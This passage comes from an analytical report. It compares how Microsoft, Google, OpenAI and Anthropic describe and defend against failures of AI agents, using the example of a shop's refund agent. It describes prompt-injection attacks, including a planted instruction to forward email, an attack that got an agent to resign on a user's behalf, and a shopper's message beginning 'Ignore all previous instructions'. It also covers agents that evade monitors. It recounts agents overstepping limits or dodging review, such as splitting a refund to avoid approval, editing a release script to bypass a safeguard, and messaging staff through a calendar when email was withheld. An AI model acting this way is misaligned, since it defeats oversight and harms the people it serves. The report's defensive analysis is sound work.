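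The taxonomy includes "agent misalignment" as an effect of other failures, not as a failure mode itself. Bryan and colleagues define it as an agent pursuing a purpose that its user or creator didn't want, and they accept that it can come from flawed data or models as well as from attacks. They list likely effects for the ten failure modes they consider unique to agents. Misalignment appears under all six security entries, which are all attacks. It doesn't appear under any of the four safety entries, including the one with the emptied database.

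This may be partly because they left out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model unless the agent setting adds something new. A model's unwanted goals might count as inherited, but giving that model access to a database seems to add something new.

Their one detailed case study is also an attack. The team built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sent it a message telling it to forward later correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored the instruction in its memory and followed it for four of ten relevant emails. In the other six cases, it hadn't checked its memory before replying. When the team revised the assistant's prompt to encourage checking, which would normally make an assistant more thorough, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

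Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes version 2.0, which came out in June 2026 and focuses even more on attackers. It adds seven failure modes after a year of tests on deployed agents, and six of them involve an adversary by definition. In "goal hijacking", for example, planted instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal. The seventh is an agent revealing how it works, which matters mainly because it helps someone plan an attack. This focus is probably due partly to the method, because red teams test what happens when skilled people attack an agent and are less likely to learn how often it goes wrong without an attack.

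Some of the findings still apply to agents that nobody attacks. Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They used approval fatigue and chains of small steps in which no single step clearly needed review but the combined result did. An agent that splits a $240 refund to avoid review is using such a chain without an attacker's help. Microsoft now recommends that approval requests summarise the underlying tool call instead of relying on the agent's own description, and that approvals become stricter as actions become harder to undo. Summarising the tool call would help against any agent that misdescribes what it is about to do.

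### Which failures reach the customer

The taxonomy is for engineers who design and test agents. A customer who only reads the product documentation and deployment advice will find controls for some of the failures that need no attacker, but not for others:

| Failure mode | What customers get |
|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of instructions | Task adherence, in preview |
| Excessive agency | Narrow roles, task adherence, reviews that code triggers |
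| Insufficient transparency and accountability | Agent identities and detailed logs |
| Loss of data provenance | Sensitivity labels that carry through to the agent's output |
| Hallucinations | Groundedness checks, not available as an agent guardrail in June 2026 |
| Objective ahead of safety | Permissions and reviews, but no check aimed at this failure |
| Bias, unfair allocation, emotional attachment, lost expertise | Mostly general principles |

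An undated Microsoft blueprint for Foundry includes both the labels and the groundedness checks, which test whether sources support an agent's answer. The principles of fairness, transparency and accountability come from Microsoft's responsible AI guidance for agents in Microsoft 365, which doesn't turn them into settings. Under Microsoft's shared responsibility model, the customer still has to configure many of these controls.

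Microsoft gives customers the most specific help with mistakes in which an agent's action doesn't match a request. The agent that emptied the database is harder to catch. It was pursuing a standing objective, so there might be no recent request to compare with the deletion, and an agent that manages a database may well need permission to delete things. A developer could require approval for bulk deletions, but would have to think of that case in advance.

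Microsoft also narrows the risk of "rogue agents" when explaining it to customers. The term comes from a list of the top ten risks for agents by OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2025) associates rogue agents with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, from spring 2026, describes them as agents that drift or are compromised, and doesn't mention concealment. Microsoft probably knew of OWASP's broader description, because Pete Bryan, who led the Red Team's taxonomy, served on OWASP's expert review board for agents.

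Microsoft's controls against rogue agents would also restrain some misaligned ones. An agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little or no code, can't change its own logic unless somebody republishes it, and administrators can disable the agent. But somebody first has to notice that something is wrong, which is harder if the agent is hiding it.

### When the agent had permission

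In the same post, Microsoft acknowledges that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve. It blames unclear boundaries, broad permissions and poorly governed tools, all of which a customer could in principle fix.

Microsoft's reply to CAISI goes further, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Microsoft answered questions from all five groups and was among the many respondents who wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks. It also argued, as Anthropic did, that current definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. These definitions come from FISMA, the US law on federal information security, and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response. FISMA's definition covers events that endanger data or systems without lawful authority, and violations of law or security policy. If an agent with a valid identity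 and the right role deletes the wrong table, that may not meet either part of the definition.

This is awkward for an identity-based approach, because as companies get better at giving agents proper accounts and permissions, more of the harm agents cause will come from actions they had permission to take. Microsoft's July guidance does at least tell customers to rehearse undoing unintended changes, such as a flood of mistaken support tickets, which they can do whether or not those changes legally count as an incident.

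## Google: "rogue actions" by mistake or by attack

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) defines rogue actions as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating" agent behaviour. The term applies whether or not somebody tricked the agent and whether or not the agent had permission, so it covers an authorised agent that deletes the wrong table.

The white paper came out in May 2025, and much of Google's later advice builds on it. The other main risk it describes is sensitive data disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information. Díaz and colleagues mostly describe this as the work of an attacker. For example, a hidden instruction might get the refund agent to look up a shopper's phone number and add it to the web address of an image in its reply. When the browser displays the reply, it requests the image, which sends the number to the attacker's server.

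An agent can also disclose data by mistake. If a user tells it to "email Mike about the project update", it might choose the wrong Mike and send him confidential plans. Díaz and colleagues class this as a rogue action, so rogue actions and data disclosure overlap.

### Controllers, limits and logs

The white paper sets out three principles for people who build agents. The first is that every agent needs well-defined human controllers. The system has to distinguish the controllers' instructions from everything else the agent reads, and ask them to confirm any critical or irreversible action, such as a large payment.

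Díaz and colleagues suggest that builders ask whether their agent can clearly distinguish trusted from untrusted input. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, objects that the only correct answer is no, so the question implies a solution that doesn't exist. Díaz and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that current models don't rigorously separate the parts of a prompt, but a team that read only the list of questions might look for a model that can.

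Google's second principle is that an agent's powers must have limits, and it goes further than least privilege. Permissions should change with the task, so that an agent helping with a short story can't delete files even if it may delete them at other times. An agent also must not be able to raise its own privileges. Willison finds the idea of changing permissions intriguing but doubts it would work well, because the only method he can think of is to have more AI adjust the permissions, and a prompt injection could influence that AI too.

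The third principle is that people must be able to observe what an agent does and, where feasible, how it plans. Díaz and colleagues want logs of inputs, tool calls and outputs, and ideally of the model's intermediate reasoning. Microsoft's logs would show which agent overpaid a shopper but not why. A log of the reasoning might show why, provided the reasoning the model wrote down is what led to the payment. Willison likes this principle best because he is less likely to notice that an attacker has taken over an agent if he can't see what it is doing.

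### Fixed rules and models that check models

Google agrees with AWS that agents need fixed limits outside the model. It thinks these limits aren't enough, because ordinary software lacks the context to judge many actions and can make an agent less useful, so it recommends two layers of defence.

The first layer is a policy engine, software that intercepts each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In the white paper's example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks for confirmation between $100 and $500. If the shop applied the same rule to refunds, the engine would allow the $38 payment for the kettle, ask for confirmation of a $240 refund and block the injected $900 payment. The engine can also base decisions on earlier actions, for instance by stopping an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has read data from a suspicious source.

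In the Google Cloud newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Chuvakin (2025) explains that each action comes with a manifest, which the engine can use to check the action's effects and other security properties. In his example, a user wants to set up a virtual machine, but a prompt injection makes the agent try to delete all the databases. The engine blocks the deletion based on the manifest. It would also block the deletion if the agent had misunderstood the user.

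Rules work poorly when the same action is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. The email might contain the summary the user wanted, or it might leak the document to an attacker, and a simple rule can't distinguish the two.

The second layer therefore uses AI models. Developers can train the main model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. They can add guard models, usually smaller ones, that scan inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. They can also have a model study the agent's plan and estimate how likely the plan is to lead to a bad outcome. Only this last method clearly helps when nobody is attacking. For example, if an agent refunds the wrong order because a shopper's honest complaint was muddled, the complaint contains no attack for a guard model to detect.

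Willison is much less enthusiastic about this layer because he has trouble seeing why a defence that can't provide guarantees is worth adding. Díaz and colleagues accept that models offer no guarantees and are inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions, but argue that they can recognise new or subtle attacks that fixed rules miss, which makes attacks harder and more expensive. That is a fair reason to add a guard model to a spending limit, but it wouldn't justify raising the limit.

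### Going rogue without an aim

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an undated web questionnaire, defines a rogue action as an operation "not aligned with the user's intent". It says the action may be accidental, because of a hallucination or a reasoning error, or malicious, because of prompt injection. Google's term doesn't require the agent to have stopped obeying and started pursuing its own ends, as "going rogue" implies in ordinary English.

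Suppose a shopper who bought two kettles asks for a refund on the broken one, and the agent refunds the other. The refund is a rogue action because the shopper didn't intend it and a reasoning error caused it, even though the agent was trying to carry out the shopper's request. The injected $900 payment is also a rogue action, but it serves the attacker's aim.

The agent that splits a $240 refund into three payments to avoid review is harder to classify. Nobody attacked it, it didn't hallucinate, and its reasoning was sound, so neither cause in the self-assessment fits. The payments may not even go against "the user's intent" if the user is the shopper, who asked for $240 and got it. The white paper's broader definition does cover them, because they violate the shop's policy.

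Google mentions misalignment elsewhere, but mostly as another word for mistakes. *Focus on Agents*, part of Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), describes accidental rogue actions as "sometimes known as misalignment" and says they may come from errors in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment. The white paper attributes rogue actions without an attacker to "fundamental misalignment or misinterpretation", but its examples, the wrong Mike and an agent that misunderstands the buttons on a website and buys something by accident, are both model errors. Deliberate misalignment would have to go under "accidental", a word that poorly describes an agent that knowingly avoids a check.

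Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, noticed the same confusion. In *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he asks whose intent an agent should be aligned with. If the travel company Expedia used Google's Gemini model to sell him a ticket, the agent might serve him, Expedia or Google. The white paper defines alignment by the user's intent, and counts an agent that emails the wrong Mike by mistake as misaligned. Shostack also quotes a different definition from Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, in which a misaligned system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer".

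Shostack otherwise thinks well of the paper. He says it has the main components of a threat model, though it isn't labelled as one, and that it can help a buyer decide which extra controls to add. He wishes it were clearer about who has to do what, especially in the passage on testing.

In SAIF, Google's *Risks* assigns each risk to "model creators", who train models, to "model consumers", who build products with them, or to both. Creators are responsible for data poisoning, both groups for prompt injection, and consumers alone for rogue actions. If the shop built its agent on Gemini, it would be responsible for what Google calls misalignment, though it can't retrain Gemini. This assignment follows from the controls Google lists for rogue actions, such as permissions and user approval, which only the shop can set up. Google also says that everyone is responsible for testing and governance,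 and its white paper describes training models to resist attacks. But the entry for rogue actions lists no training task for creators that addresses a model's own goals.

The self-assessment also focuses more on attacks. Of its seven questions, those on identity, logs, user control and limits inside tools cover controls that would help with any rogue action. But the question about testing covers only how the agent handles prompt injection, so a shop could answer yes without checking how often its agent refunds the wrong item by mistake.

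### Limits inside the tools

*Safety and Security for AI Agents* (June 2026 version) gives more practical advice to developers who build agents with Google's open-source Agent Development Kit (ADK). It recommends building limits into the tools themselves, so that each tool offers only the actions the developer wants the agent to take.

This works because a tool in the ADK receives two kinds of input. The model writes the arguments, such as an order number, but not the tool context, which the developer's code sets. In Google's example, a database tool reads the context to check which tables it may use and whether it may change anything. If the model requests another table, the tool blocks the request and returns an error message.

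With this method, the shop could build a refund tool that accepts only an order number, looks up the date and price itself, and pays no more than the price. The model couldn't enter $900, because the tool would have no field for an amount. Google also shows a check that runs before a tool and compares the user ID in the model's request with the ID of the signed-in user. That check would stop the agent from refunding another shopper's order, but the agent could still refund the wrong one of the shopper's two kettles.

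The ADK page lists a broader range of risks than the self-assessment. It includes "misalignment & goal corruption", which covers misread instructions and "reward hacking", the pursuit of a proxy goal that leads to harm. The agent that refunds everyone would fit this category. Google warns that Gemini's built-in content filters won't address misalignment and that developers need additional checks.

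Those checks work less well against reward hacking than against misread instructions or attacks. If the agent refunds everyone, each refund may go to the right shopper, for a real order, at the right price, and the tool would allow them all. The page lists vague instructions, hallucination and several kinds of attack as sources of risk, but not training that gave the model the wrong goal.

### Chrome's browsing agent

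Google runs its own agent in Chrome, so it can't leave the controls to a customer. The agent, called auto browse, can open websites and click on things for a user. Google launched it on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Parker (2025) described the defences the month before in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. He calls prompt injection the primary new threat to such browsers, since any page or product review might contain malicious instructions.

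Suppose a user asks an agent to shop for a T-shirt. One Gemini model reads the shop's pages and plans each step. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed step serves the user's goal and vetoes any that don't. The critic sees only a description of the step, not the unfiltered page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. After a veto, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user.

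Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. In the full design, the agent can read some sites and both read and act on others, and a gating function must approve additions to either list. This is close to the changing permissions that Willison doubted. Parker's answer to the problem Willison raised is to keep untrusted web content away from the gating functions, as Chrome does with the critic. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

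Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. The agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, which is a weaker promise and depends partly on a model recognising the purchase. Parker says these confirmations protect against the model's mistakes as well as attacks.

The critic could also help with mistakes, because it judges whether a step serves the user's goal and might veto one that doesn't, whatever the reason. But it may miss a shirt in the wrong size if the description of the step leaves out the size. Chrome's automated tests measure how often malicious sites derail the agent. Parker doesn't describe a similar test of how often the agent makes mistakes on harmless sites.

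### The $10,000 refund

In August 2026, Google published *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), which describes a refund agent much like the one in this report's example. Saboo and Dong built the agent with Gemini and released the code. "Zero trust" here means assuming that somebody can trick the model. In their scenario, a shopper with a damaged $149 order tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions, refund $10,000, and run a script that prints the host computer's environment variables, settings that often include secret keys.

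Like AWS, Saboo and Dong don't rely on instructions to the model, and they put three layers of protection outside it.

The first is a digital signature on every change the agent makes to the database. If someone later changes a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches and an audit raises an alert. The signature wouldn't stop the shopper's attack, because a fooled agent would sign the $10,000 refund with its genuine key.

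The second layer is a sandbox for the code the agent writes to calculate deductions such as restocking fees. The sandbox has no network connection and stops any script after five seconds. The shopper's script would print the sandbox's variables instead of the host's.

The third layer is a gateway that checks text going into and out of the model for card numbers, secret keys, phrases typical of an attack, and database updates with the wrong amount. Saboo and Dong supply four tests. The gateway should block a reply containing a payment token, a prompt that starts "Ignore all safety directives", and a database update for $10,000, and allow an update for $149. The code in the post passes all four. The tests run without a model, so they show only how the rules treat four pieces of text, not how often the agent would go wrong.

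The shopper's message in the post would get past the check for suspicious phrases. The list includes "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00", but the shopper writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and asks for "$10,000", so neither phrase matches. The message would reach the model, and the gateway would then have to stop the refund, which it would do at the database if the agent tried to record $10,000.

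The check on database updates is also flawed because it only looks for the characters "149.00" somewhere in the command. It would normally block a $38 refund for a kettle. It would also block a $134.10 refund on the $149 order after a 10% restocking fee, even though calculating such deductions is part of this agent's job. But it would allow a refund of $1,149.00. Demonstration code can be simple, but a shop that copied this rule would consistently enforce a limit that is often wrong.

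A better gateway would look up the price of each order. It still wouldn't detect the mistake if the agent misread a complaint and refunded $149 for an order that had arrived intact. None of the four tests covers this kind of mistake.

### Google's reply to CAISI

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Google called for benchmarks designed for agents in its reply to CAISI. Such benchmarks could measure mistakes as well as resistance to attacks.

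The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body Google helped found, also uses Google's vocabulary in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). The Forum links to Google's white paper and lists rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure as its first two concerns, followed by attacks on a model's training and by unsafe configuration. It calls prompt injection a core driver of rogue actions. It recommends research on making agents more reliable but doesn't name misalignment. It also leaves out the white paper's statement that rogue actions can happen without malicious input, though this is only weak evidence of Google's own view because the Forum was writing on behalf of all its members.

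## OpenAI: manipulation by outsiders and monitoring by the provider

Most of what OpenAI has published on agent safety is about outsiders who try to manipulate an agent. In September 2026 it also began monitoring customers' agents for misalignment, and it can stop some of them while they are working.

### Advice for developers

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* is a general guide for developers who build on its models. It is undated, but its sample code uses GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, so this version probably dates from then or later.

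Much of the guide is about the user. OpenAI suggests making users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. It also says that shorter inputs leave less room for prompt injection and that a menu can be safer than a text box. If shoppers could only choose an order and a reason from two menus, nobody could write to the shop's refund agent about a $900 payment. But the agent would also lose much of its value, which comes from being able to read complaints in people's own words.

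Some of OpenAI's other recommendations would help even when the shopper is honest. OpenAI recommends that a person review outputs before anyone uses them, with access to the information they are based on. At the shop, the clerk would see the original complaint as well as the agent's summary of it. OpenAI also tells developers to test with representative inputs as well as inputs from someone trying to break the product. Unlike the test in Google's self-assessment, testing with representative inputs might reveal that the shop's agent sometimes refunds the wrong kettle.

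The guide doesn't discuss which tools an agent should have or how much it may spend. OpenAI has separate guidance on confirmation and consent for models that operate a computer, so this omission doesn't show that the company overlooked the subject. Still, a developer who read only the general guide would learn more about checking text than about limiting actions.

### How much a better prompt helps

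The guide also recommends prompt engineering, which means giving the model more context and a few good examples of what it should do. The shop could include an example in which a shopper has bought two kettles and the agent asks which one is broken. That would probably prevent some wrong refunds.

It would do so only if the model recognised that a new complaint resembled the example and acted accordingly. This is why AWS does not count prompts as a security control.

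OpenAI has measured how much written instructions help. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it put models to work in realistic office applications, such as email and sales software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish it. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier model. The figures are the percentage of tests with each outcome:

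| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The written policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions. But Astra, the better model, still made an unauthorised transaction in about 4% of tests after OpenAI had told it when to ask for approval. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. The remaining failures support Microsoft's advice to have code, not the model, trigger the approval request.

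The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern in a test that OpenAI reports in the same document. The institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it is hard to know what it would have done on a real network.

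A better prompt might stop the agent from splitting a $240 refund into three payments, depending on why the agent does it. If it took the $100 limit too literally, telling it that the limit applies to each order would probably be enough. If it understood the purpose of the limit and was avoiding review, a better prompt would be less likely to help, because the agent already knew what the shop wanted.

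### Prompt injection as a con

In its March 2026 post on prompt injection, OpenAI relies less on the model to obey instructions. Early attacks could be as simple as adding commands for AI agents to a Wikipedia article, but a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that the post reproduces reads like an office email. After a friendly greeting, the sender brings up some restructuring materials and mentions that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

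Some companies put a filter in front of an agent to catch malicious text, but OpenAI says these filters usually miss fully developed attacks. A filter can search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", but the office email looks normal unless you know that the compliance system is fake. To catch attacks like this, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the facts it needs.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer sets rules but expects some callers to fool the worker anyway, perhaps by claiming that a refund never arrived, so fixed systems limit how much any one customer can get. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a person in the same job, and to build those.

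This advice is practical because many companies already have such controls for their staff. But the comparison may understate the risk. A story that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others, whereas a second clerk might not believe it, and an agent can answer far more people in a day. The shop might need a limit on total daily refunds that it never needed for its clerks.

Refund limits, like AWS's security box, would also reduce the damage from mistakes. OpenAI's other method, source-sink analysis, is designed for attacks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. In the refund agent, the complaint is a source and the payment tool is a sink. An engineer who looks only for such pairs could miss an agent that can delete a database but reads nothing from outsiders, because it has no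 source.

OpenAI uses the method in ChatGPT. It says that most attacks it knows of try to get the assistant to send private information to a third party, and that most of these fail because the model is trained to refuse. For the rest, a safeguard called Safe Url is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the step and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

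### Training an attacker against Atlas

OpenAI also tries to find attacks before outsiders do. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for Atlas, its web browser, whose agent can click and type for the user.

OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The attacking model writes a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator, which works out how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the instruction, and repeats this several times before producing a final attack. It has an advantage over outside attackers because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's reasoning.

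According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attacks produced simple failures, such as making an agent print certain words or take one wrong step. The new attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not. In one attack, it placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf.

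OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that had worked, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around the model. The company still doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

Later results suggest that this kind of training works, up to a point. OpenAI used it for Astra, and in its internal tests of instructions hidden in outside content, the share of queries in which the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra, with safeguards on, against 1,810 selected attacks and allowed repeated attempts. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27% for Sol. Gray Swan's estimate matters more to the shop than OpenAI's figures, because someone seeking a $900 refund can submit repeated complaints.

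OpenAI also asks users to stay logged out of sites the agent doesn't need, read confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". It explains that such instructions make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. They also leave more room for the agent to misjudge what the user wants, but OpenAI doesn't give that as a reason.

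OpenAI's advice has changed slightly over time. *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) also told users to watch the agent while it worked on a sensitive site, such as a bank's, and reported that attackers had not yet adopted prompt injection to a significant extent. A shorter, undated web page with the same title omits both points but still mentions a Watch Mode for ChatGPT's agent.

### Monitoring for misalignment

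The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped found, didn't name misalignment in its reply to CAISI, but OpenAI did in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model with advanced hacking skills could do severe damage. Somebody could misuse it, or the model could take "unauthorized, misaligned actions" with no malicious user involved. OpenAI had in mind a recent case in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

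OpenAI had been monitoring agents inside the company, and with Astra it extended this monitoring to customers. Automated classifiers check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's undated developer documentation page, *Misalignment monitoring*, lists access to sensitive data, transfers of that data and destructive changes as examples of what the system reviews.

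Payments aren't on that list, though the list may be incomplete. If the monitor did examine the three $80 payments, it might have an advantage over Microsoft's task adherence check, because the agent could have written in its reasoning that smaller payments would avoid review.

Coverage depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. OpenAI can recognise a continuing conversation and block it if the agent uses the Responses API, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, in any of three ways: preserving the model's reasoning between requests, keeping a connection open, or condensing a long conversation. If an agent uses the Responses API without any of these, OpenAI monitors it and can send alerts, but doesn't stop it automatically. The system doesn't cover agents that use Chat Completions, an alternative interface.

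OpenAI's other descriptions of the coverage don't quite match. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, says the company added monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in the model's external deployment. That looks too broad, because developers can also connect tools through Chat Completions. The customer help page, OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, names only the three ways of maintaining a conversation and doesn't mention monitoring when none of them is used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* is more cautious, saying that the company monitors "most" internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (November 2026). The developer page is the most detailed, and a customer would do best to rely on it.

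The help page also refers only to Astra models, so a shop that moved its refund agent to a different OpenAI model to save money shouldn't assume that the monitoring would still apply.

### What happens after a flag

In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a flag can pause the conversation. The user can then read an explanation, compare it with what they wanted and, if the option is available, let the agent continue. OpenAI advises leaving the task stopped if the user can't tell whether it should continue. In some cases, such as on a phone or when the customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain no data, the user gets no detailed explanation and can't resume the conversation.

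When OpenAI blocks a request that a business makes through the API, the business's software receives an error code and the conversation can't resume. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending out further actions, avoid retrying automatically, keep the records, and have someone check what the agent has already done. If the software ignored the error code, it might still carry out a payment that the model had requested before the block.

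OpenAI decides whether to stop the conversation, but its monitor works alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action first, so the agent may have deleted the files before OpenAI steps in. Stopping the conversation doesn't restore them. Microsoft's check leaves the decision to the developer, who can make it in time to prevent the deletion.

Customers can also ask for alerts, which OpenAI sends to a server they run. The first message contains only an identifier, which the customer must use to request the details. These may omit the reason or give it only as a category, without explaining what happened. An alert that OpenAI paused a request doesn't confirm that the work stopped. OpenAI warns that alerts don't provide a complete audit history, so the shop would still need its own logs.

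OpenAI handles suspected misuse differently from misalignment flags. Under the checks it introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI emails a warning to an organisation whose requests repeatedly look dangerous. If the requests continue, it ends the organisation's access to the model, usually after seven days. It can also block an individual user. A misalignment flag doesn't mean the user is suspected of misuse, and OpenAI says it doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed either.

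### Misunderstanding or misalignment

OpenAI describes the purpose of monitoring more mildly to customers than in its safety reports. On its developer page, OpenAI says the system checks whether an agent is "properly interpreting the user's instructions", and it uses similar language on its help page. A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI is looking for misunderstandings.

The categories in OpenAI's system card go much further. The card grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or disguising an action to get around a security control. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. These grades come from OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the monitoring system for customers is similar, according to the card.

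OpenAI tested how often Astra might do such things by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and none at level 4, while Sol received 73 at level 3. In one case, a user asked Astra to release emergency changes from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, so Astra edited the release script to make an exception.

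OpenAI attributes most misalignment in coding to eagerness to finish the task, combined with a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. The agent that splits the refund could be doing the same. Its conduct would then fall between a misunderstanding and deliberate evasion, and the wording on the developer page clearly covers only misunderstandings.

OpenAI tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions, because the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. In its safety reports, OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the main protection, and it hopes to train future models well enough that they never trigger the monitor.

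The monitor is also least dependable against an agent that hides what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to. Those conditions were artificial, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra behaved better than Sol overall. But OpenAI says that if the decline continues in future models, it would probably soon be much less confident that this monitoring can detect many kinds of misalignment.

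## Anthropic: harm by an agent that works as designed

Anthropic's secure deployment guide is for customers who run its coding agent, Claude Code, or use its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents. In the version of 20 November 2026, Anthropic gives two causes of unintended actions, prompt injection and model error. It gives no example of model error, but it illustrates prompt injection with a malicious file containing instructions to send customer data to an outside server. A network rule blocks the request.

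If the shop built its refund agent with this toolkit, permission rules would determine whether each tool call runs, is blocked or needs a person's approval. One built-in rule would help with accidents as much as attacks. In the default mode, the software asks for approval before running a command that it recognises would delete the agent's working directory or another critical folder, even if the customer has a rule allowing the command. Anthropic warns that this is only a permission check, and that a customer who wants to control what the agent can write needs limits on the files themselves.

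The agent can also run in isolation. A container gives the agent its own view of files and the network but shares the host computer's kernel (the core of the operating system), so a flaw in the kernel could let the agent escape. A virtual machine has a separate kernel but takes more work to set up.

In the guide, Anthropic advises keeping credentials away from the agent altogether. The agent sends a keyless request to a proxy, a relay program outside its sandbox, which adds the key and forwards the request. A dishonest shopper then couldn't get the refund agent to reveal the shop's payment key, because the agent wouldn't have it. The proxy can also block connections to any domain that isn't on a list. Anthropic points out that the agent can still send any data to a domain on the list, and that code in its lightweight sandbox may be able to disguise where it is connecting.

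These controls work whatever the agent's reasons, so they would also limit the damage from a mistake. But they mostly limit what the agent can reach, and a refund agent has to reach the payment service. If it refunds the wrong kettle, the proxy still adds the key. The guide has a better control for mistakes in files, an overlay filesystem, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer so that somebody can look at them before keeping or discarding them.

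### Three examples without an attacker

In its March 2026 reply to CAISI, Anthropic describes a failure that the deployment guide hardly covers, in which an uncompromised agent works properly but does harm within its permissions. It gives three examples.

In the first example, a user tells an agent to delete last month's emails "and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. If the mailbox held 400 emails from the last month and 150 from that person, with 12 in both groups, the agent would delete 538 emails instead of 12. The agent's reading is arguably the more natural one, and a human assistant might have done the same.

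The second agent has no access to email but can edit a calendar. It discovers that it can message someone by writing in the description of a one-on-one meeting. If the employer had withheld email to keep the agent from contacting staff, the agent would have got around that restriction with a permission the employer gave it.

The third agent is not allowed to use the HR system, but it works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. For example, if a budget sets aside $400,000 to pay a team of four, and three offer letters add up to $290,000, the fourth person earns $110,000.

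Anthropic argues that these aren't bugs in the usual sense. People use agents because agents can work out how to do a job without being told how, and the same ability produces the harm. Whether a particular method is resourceful or unwelcome may depend on something the agent can't see, such as why it has no email access.

The reply also describes how an agent can poison its own memory, without an attacker, by saving a mistaken inference and later treating it as settled. If a manager once approved a refund to a new card, the refund agent might note that such refunds are allowed. Scanning shoppers' complaints wouldn't catch this, because the agent wrote the false note.

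### The legal definition of an incident

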